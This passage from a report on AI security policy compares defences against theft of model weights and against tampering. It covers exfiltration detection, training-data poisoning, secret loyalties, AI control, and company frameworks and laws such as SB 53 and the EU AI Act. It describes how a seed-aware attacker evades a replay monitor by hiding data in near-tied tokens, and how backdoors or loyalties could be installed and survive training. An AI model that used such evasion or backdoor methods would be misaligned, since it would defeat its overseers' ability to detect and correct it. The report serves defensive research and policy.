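A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), found the original check much less dependable when tested on four models against an attacker who could not see the seed. The check never detected the attack and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest traffic. The false alarms occurred partly because the follow-up raised an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues rate each token as safe, suspicious or dangerous but do not specify how to combine the ratings over time.

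Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up evidence across many answers. A mismatch counts for little if two tokens were nearly tied, because rounding often causes such mismatches, and for more if one token was clearly ahead. Their method typically caught the same attacker within 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms.

An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where mismatches look innocent. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the new method missed this attacker in every 250-answer test, even at the highest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. Leaking 2 terabytes at that rate would take more than 500 trillion tokens, and longer monitoring might catch it. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers. An attacker who stole a signing key this way could approve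 a tampered model, so developers should keep signing keys off the servers that answer users.

### Weights as a starting point

RAND's practical argument for starting with weights also applies to integrity, so a developer that wants a quick success against tampering should probably start there too. Finished weights are in a few known places, few people need to change them, and the approved version can serve as a reference to check for changes. Training data, by contrast, keeps changing and comes from many outsiders.

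The easiest tampering to prevent may not be the most dangerous, though, and a developer can work on preventing theft and tampering at the same time. Protecting weights against the most capable states requires special buildings and chips that take years to develop. Hashing a 2-terabyte model takes minutes, so it would make little sense to delay the hash check until the buildings are ready.

A later standard by Thiergart and colleagues builds on RAND's framework and takes the term SL5 from it, but aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It treats poisoned training data as a kind of malicious code. A developer has to keep samples of the attacks it detects and record which version of its detector screened which data, so that it can screen the data again when detectors improve. The standard's building requirements also depend on whether the developer is worried only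 about theft of weights and keys or about sabotage as well, which suggests that a building designed to prevent theft may not be enough to prevent sabotage.

At the lowest level of protection for research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add only four measures, such as intrusion detection, to the framework for protecting weights, because the basic controls overlap so much.

The weight framework is evidently a convenient foundation, but this history does not show that integrity depends on it. A developer could screen its training data and record its sources without reaching any Security Level, though it would still need basic access control to keep intruders from editing the records.

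### When only one aim matters

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, but people can still tamper with them. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model needs to know that it has the genuine file and that nobody changes it later. It needs signatures and hash checks for this, but has no reason to cap how fast the weights can leave its servers.

Publishing the weights both harms and helps integrity. It gives every attacker the original, which makes a convincing fake easier to prepare. But it also lets outsiders compare copies, search the model for backdoors and report what they find without needing the developer's permission.

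Protecting weights from theft does not protect a model from poisoned public data. A poisoned web page could give the model a backdoor during training, and storing the weights in a perfectly secure enclave afterward would not remove it. Secrecy might even delay the backdoor's discovery, because no outsider could examine the weights.

### Where secrecy gets in the way of integrity

An auditor looking for hidden behaviour may want to run a series of experiments directly on the weights, each suggested by the results of the last. But a weight enclave runs only tested and signed code, so each new program has to wait for approval. If approval took a day, an investigation that needed 20 small programs would take about four working weeks. A developer could approve a flexible set of tools in advance, but flexible tools are more likely to leak weights.

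Giving outside auditors their own copy of the weights would avoid the wait but create another target for thieves. RAND's SL3 prohibits any third-party service from accessing the weights, so the auditors would probably have to work on the developer's systems.

Limits on outgoing data can also hide evidence of tampering. A developer can save bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from the outgoing data, but that reasoning may be one of the best places to look for a secret loyalty. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (2026), Banerjee compares monitoring this reasoning to keeping a human sleeper agent permanently connected to a brain scanner. To get both protections, the developer would have to run the monitor inside the enclave and let only its alerts out.

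RAND recommends making small random changes to outputs at SL4. If these changes altered the text, they could cause mismatches when a trusted server replayed the answers. The developer could run the replay check before making the changes, but an attacker who controlled the later step could then hide data in the changes. A better solution might be to generate the changes from a recorded seed, so that the trusted server can reproduce them.

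Backups create a simpler conflict. After an attack, a developer needs a clean copy of the model to restore, and storing backups at several sites keeps one intruder from corrupting them all. But each backup is another copy to steal. The 32-byte hash is useless to a thief, so the developer can safely keep it in a dozen places, but restoring the model still requires at least one full backup. RAND's SL5 rules out any system for recovering lost encryption keys, so a saboteur who destroyed the only key would make every copy that depended on it unusable.

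Keeping a data filter secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. A developer could publish a hash of each version without revealing anything useful about how the filter works. An auditor who later examined the filter under a confidentiality agreement could use the hash to confirm that it was the version the developer had committed to.

### RAND and Banerjee on what to protect first

RAND would start by protecting the weights, while Banerjee's first essay argues that protecting the training data matters most. They are mostly answering different questions, since RAND asked which asset was most important and most practical to protect from theft, and Banerjee asked how to keep a model free of secret changes.

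RAND and Banerjee draw opposite conclusions from the fact that developers have little exclusive control over public training data. RAND considers the data less practical to protect, while Banerjee considers it dangerous because a wide range of attackers can add to it. Both conclusions are reasonable. There is little point in keeping text secret when anyone can download it, but a developer still has to worry about who wrote it.

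Banerjee's ranking also has weak points. In the same essay, Banerjee concedes that swapping the model would bypass every defence of the training data, and found little evidence that poisoned public data has caused serious damage.

Banerjee's later essay focuses more on people with access to a company's training systems, especially executives and agents of foreign states. Banerjee predicts that an attacker will probably wait until AI can automate AI research, then direct one of the company's research AIs to install a secret loyalty, because the work would be too hard for one person. The loyalty also has to survive the rest of training. If the attacker installs it in the ninth month of a year-long run, three more months of legitimate training might remove it.

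If this prediction is right, access control, logging and vetting become more important relative to screening web pages. Weight security already requires these controls, so the later essay fits the idea of starting from weights better than the first does, although Banerjee does not draw this conclusion.

The later essay also argues that defenders have five structural advantages against secret loyalties:

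- They may be able to recreate the attack on a test model and learn what traces it leaves.
- They can monitor what people ask AI researchers to do, because an attacker has to describe the loyalty in fairly plain language.
- They can have models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all.
- They can shut out an attacker they have caught, which makes another attempt by the same person much harder.
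- They can test for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, plus perhaps 500 to 2,000 less likely ones if all the relevant insiders count.

Banerjee compares secret loyalties with misaligned AI, whose unwanted goals arise without an attacker. The comparison doesn't cover whether tampering is easier to prevent than theft, so a developer can't use it to decide which to tackle first.

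Some of the advantages also depend on keeping the weights secret. An attacker who has stolen the weights can install the loyalty on their own machines, with help from some other AI, and the developer will have no messages to monitor. The attacker still has to get the altered model onto the developer's servers, but the ability to work unmonitored is one of the better reasons to think that preventing theft helps prevent tampering.

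The other advantages have limits too. Banerjee calls the idea of recreating the attack a weak claim, and cryptographers have proved that, for some simpler models, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who knows the method. Checking one company's model against another's is less reliable if both companies trained on the same poisoned web pages. It also requires a comparable rival, and Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead. A state whose agent is caught can recruit another. In earlier experiments, asking models directly about their loyalties never revealed them, so testing for 25 names would require realistic situations in which a loyal model could benefit its principal.

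All of these advantages assume that companies have good monitoring, logging and security in place. Banerjee is not confident that they do.

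## What do companies, standards and laws require on theft and on tampering?

Nearly all published AI security policies and laws cover theft of model weights. Most now mention tampering too, but few require a specific check that would detect it, and hardly any mention data filters.

### The texts side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, and a separate roadmap by Anthropic (2026) lists dated goals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the company's most dangerous models, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets new legal requirements. The table below uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

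Two of the texts, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act, are laws. Makers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU act. NIST published SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI, in 2024. US and allied security agencies published joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, in 2025.

| Text | Theft of weights | Tampering with weights | Training data | Code or filters |
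| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, as a goal, with a prototype check | Part of a monitoring goal | Code review, as advice to the industry |
| OpenAI | Yes | Names integrity but lists no check | Listed as an asset to protect | Code changes need approval; nothing on protecting filters |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, using RAND's levels | Not a stated aim | No | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
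| EU AI Act | Yes, for the largest models | In general terms | Yes, for high-risk systems | In general terms |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in detail | Partly | Yes, briefly | Only code that can reach the weights |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Yes | Yes | Yes, including poisoning | Code, but not filters by name |
| *AI Data Security* | Outside its scope | Little | Yes, in detail | Little |

A "no" means that the text does not name the problem. A general duty to keep systems secure may still cover it.

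### What the companies promise

Anthropic's stated security aims have widened. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security half of the standard as "protecting model weights from being illicitly obtained". The company's October 2026 roadmap defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models.

The roadmap also reports that Anthropic has built a working prototype of a defence against tampering. It runs on the systems that answer users and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own ends. While building the prototype, engineers began signing all internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype targets model swaps, not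 backdoors from training, and Anthropic has not described a test against an attacker who controls the server.

Anthropic has stopped routinely checking a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution. The check found nothing that existing processes had missed, and a later rerun again flagged nothing.

This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the result is only weak evidence that the data contains no poison. The review looked for serious inconsistencies that Claude could detect. If an attacker had hidden 250 poisoned examples in the data and the reviewers had sampled 1 percent of it at random, the sample would have had about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them. The Phantom Transfer experiments showed that the difficulty is recognising a poisoned example.

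Anthropic's policy uses its strongest wording in its advice to the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once models can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with "stolen or modified model weights". It expects this to require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. It also wants controls on insiders that apply to everyone, including the chief executive, and specifically mentions unauthorised modification of models.

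Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this advice unilaterally, because a less careful rival might then set the pace of AI development. It does promise to meet the standard in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic's own plans are less demanding, and it describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of theft, sabotage or manipulated training. By July 2027, it aims to have completed most of a list of security improvements, which would help protect both the weights and the training process. It addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

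The roadmap also gives some evidence of how soon anyone could reach SL5. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had tested prototype environments to see how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that these environments would also need.

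OpenAI promises to maintain the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its critical assets, including weights and training data. The measures it lists are better suited to protecting confidentiality. They include encryption, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, approval by several people, staff screening and confined environments for running models. Some of these also hinder tampering, but the list does not include comparing the weights in use with an approved copy or screening training data for poisoning. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so it may do both.

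The older framework is more useful on changes. For models with what it calls High capability, OpenAI requires staff to authorise, test, document and approve every change to systems and infrastructure, and to be able to reverse it. Changes to critical infrastructure should have several approvers. If OpenAI treats its training code and data filters as critical infrastructure, this rule would make secret edits much harder. OpenAI also recognises that a model might cause severe harm because an adversary has subverted it. It suggests safeguards, such as logging an agent's actions in a database nobody can edit, that apply whether the cause is an attacker or a failure of training.

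For models at the next level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release. Safeguards during development matter for integrity because attackers can poison a model long before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that new monitoring would have a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had become the first to reach Critical, because of its hacking ability.

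Google DeepMind's framework is the narrowest of the three on theft and tampering. It recommends a RAND Security Level for each dangerous capability, based on the harm that could follow if someone stole the weights. Those levels do not measure resistance to tampering, so the framework does not measure it either.

### California's law

SB 53 has the clearest legal wording on tampering. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law therefore applies the same requirement to tampering and theft.

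However, the act does not set a level of security. According to CIO Dive, it requires developers to disclose their risk management protocols. A developer could comply by describing modest protections and carrying them out. If it promised to check the hash of its weights every month and did not, it could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The wording also leaves out several attacks that worry Banerjee and Aarne. If a poisoned web page gives a model a backdoor, nobody has modified the weights without permission, because the developer's own training run produced them. The wording arguably also leaves out a chief executive's secret but authorised change, which Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity covers. California could cover more attacks by borrowing that definition and adding training data, code and filters.

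"Unreleased" is also ambiguous. It could cover all weights that the developer has never published, including those of a chatbot that millions of people use, or only the weights of models not yet on the market. The broader reading makes more sense, since theft and tampering are at least as harmful once people rely on a model.

The law has weaker rules for reporting incidents than for preventing them. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating weights without authorisation counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would generally not have to report it on this ground, even though other companies might have trained on the same poisoned pages.

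GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's 2025 security standard was about obtaining weights, but SB 53 also covers modifying them.

### The European rules

Of the two laws, only the EU AI Act mentions data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against manipulated training data and tampering with pre-trained components.

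This duty falls on the provider of the high-risk system, who may not be able to carry it out. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model can check its own fine-tuning data, but it usually can't see the trillions of tokens the original model was trained on. The original model's developer can see them but has a vaguer duty. Under Article 55, the makers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act's explanatory text on this duty mentions leaks, unauthorised releases and theft, but not poisoning. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

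The Code of Practice gives some of the detail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, adapts the code's security rules for a fictional developer in its template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025). The template summarises measures to encrypt unreleased weights, limit staff's unmonitored access to them, and reduce the threat from insiders. METR warns that the template may not follow the code in every respect.

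The code's appendix on insiders goes a little further, covering sabotage by AI models as well as by people and including a check of training data for signs of tampering. OpenAI's May 2026 framework uses nearly the same headings and covers staff screening, training and confined environments, but leaves out the check on training data.

One exemption shows how much the code focuses on theft. A developer is exempt from the security rules if an open-weight model is more capable than its own. This makes sense for theft, because nobody gains much by stealing a model when they can download a better one. It makes much less sense for tampering, because a bank that uses a mid-range model to write software is just as exposed to a backdoor whether or not a stronger model is free to download.

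The code has better reporting rules than SB 53. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including exfiltration of its weights, within five days, even if no one is hurt. An attack that altered the weights would probably count too, though exfiltration is the code's only example.

### Government guidance

NIST's SP 800-218A is the broadest of these texts, but it is voluntary. It recommends protecting both weights and training data from unauthorised access and modification. It also advises developers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it, record where the data came from, and provide hashes or signatures so that users can verify a model. It extends NIST's existing advice on secure software, so it covers code too.

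Banerjee and Aarne's claim that integrity lacks a framework like RAND's is still fair. SP 800-218A specifies what a developer should protect, but not how strong the protection has to be against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. A company could follow every recommendation using tools that would stop only an amateur. NIST has also treated theft separately, in draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models that lists preventing model theft as an objective.

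*AI Data Security* covers data in the most detail. Besides signatures and provenance records, it discusses two related attacks: buying expired web addresses, and editing a site such as Wikipedia just before a dataset's compilers copy it. It also recommends attaching a hash to each item in a dataset.

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapt NIST's general AI risk framework for developers of large models. They tell developers to track vulnerabilities from data poisoning even if nobody can yet measure them, and in 2025 they added a warning that removing a backdoor may be intractable. The advice on tracking is sensible because companies tend to neglect risks they can't measure.

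Guidance can also mention tampering but offer little to address it. In its guide to securing the AI lifecycle, RAND warns that someone could steal or alter the weights of a deployed model, and says that encryption, access controls and version monitoring help protect them. It then lists six controls: two on who can reach the weights, one on keeping them on secure servers, and three on encryption. None is version monitoring or a hash check. RAND also lists the threats that each control addresses. Of the 16 threat entries, 15 are forms of theft or extraction, and the other is a flaw in checking users' permissions.

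Encryption is a weak substitute for those checks. Some forms of encryption detect changes to a file, but an insider with the key can decrypt the weights, edit them and re-encrypt them.

### What Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies lack the expertise and commercial incentive to stop states from tampering with their models, so they make four proposals.

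The first is the set of red-team exercises on break-ins and poisoning. Their precedent is Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools in 1997 to simulate attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure. The exercise showed that the defences were inadequate and helped lead to what became US Cyber Command.

The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. The poisoning teams would work on replicas of training systems, because corrupting a real run could waste millions of dollars. They would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these in later rounds, so that the company learns the minimum protection it needs. Banerjee and Aarne say they don't know how to test poisoning during pre-training realistically, since later training might remove the effect.

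By the third year, the exercises could become compulsory for developers that have large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the four proposals would not impose regulatory burdens on industry.

They also want NIST to write voluntary standards covering theft and tampering together, with integrity protections at three levels that match RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. The lowest level would protect against attackers with about ten experienced people and $1 million, the next against about 100 people with $10 million over a year, and the highest against 1,000 people with up to $1 billion over several years. The standards would cover the history of training data, access controls and insider threats, and would let customers verify which model and system instructions they are using and whether the developer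 trained the model on its published statement of values.

The third proposal is the centre for sharing warnings, which would also include data centre operators. The White House's AI Action Plan had already called for a similar centre for critical industries that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want to include the companies that build AI as well. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because existing protections for companies that share security information may not cover details of a poisoning attack. Banerjee and Aarne therefore ask the government to create an explicit exemption.

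Finally, they want government research agencies to hire three programme managers. One would work on detecting backdoors and secret loyalties, building on TrojAI, an earlier US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers in AI. Another would work on secure infrastructure. The third would work on AI control, which means getting useful work from a possibly compromised model while monitoring it, restricting what it can do, and requiring independent models to agree before it takes an important action. AI control is the best safeguard of the three if everything else fails, because it doesn't require anyone to find the backdoor first.

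No government agency appears to have responded publicly to the proposals as a set. The most contentious proposal is probably the compulsory stage of the red-team exercises, because companies would have to let government hackers into systems that hold their trade secrets.

### Is anyone writing Security Levels for tampering?

Parts of an integrity standard exist. The SL5 draft covers tampering as well as theft, but only for the top security level. In 2025 NIST began adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, including a version for AI developers. The catalogue already has a control for detecting unauthorised changes to software and information, which NIST could fairly easily apply to weights. OpenAI says its security practices align with the same catalogue. None of these yet gives companies a scale like RAND's, on which they could report that they can stop a crime syndicate, but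 not a state, from altering their models.

Such a scale would be hard to write for tampering by RAND's method, which assigns each defence to a level by the weakest attacker it has to stop. The defences against the weakest attackers are not always the easiest to build. An amateur can publish 250 poisoned web pages, so screening public data would belong at level 1. But reliable screening is still an unsolved research problem, and a level 1 that no company could meet would be useless. Checking the hash of finished weights is easy, but it blocks an attack that requires access to the developer's servers, which amateurs rarely have, so it would belong at a higher level.

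Banerjee and Aarne's plan to start at SL3 leaves out amateur attackers, but the problem remains because stronger attackers can also publish web pages. A workable standard might grade developers on how they handle poisoned data, such as how many planted samples their filters catch. It would make claims about which attackers a developer can stop only for weights, code and filters.

The standard would also have to define a successful attack. Theft succeeds if the thief gets a usable copy of the weights, but tampering is a matter of degree. An attacker might slightly slant a model's answers about one country, or plant a backdoor that works one time in ten. Before scoring such attacks, experts would have to agree on how much hidden influence counts as success.

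Banerjee and Aarne want the standards for theft to cover integrity too, so that companies do not face several competing sets of rules. Under a combined standard, a company with excellent protection against theft could earn a high overall level even if one engineer could edit its data filters alone. The standard could avoid this by giving each company separate ratings for theft and tampering.
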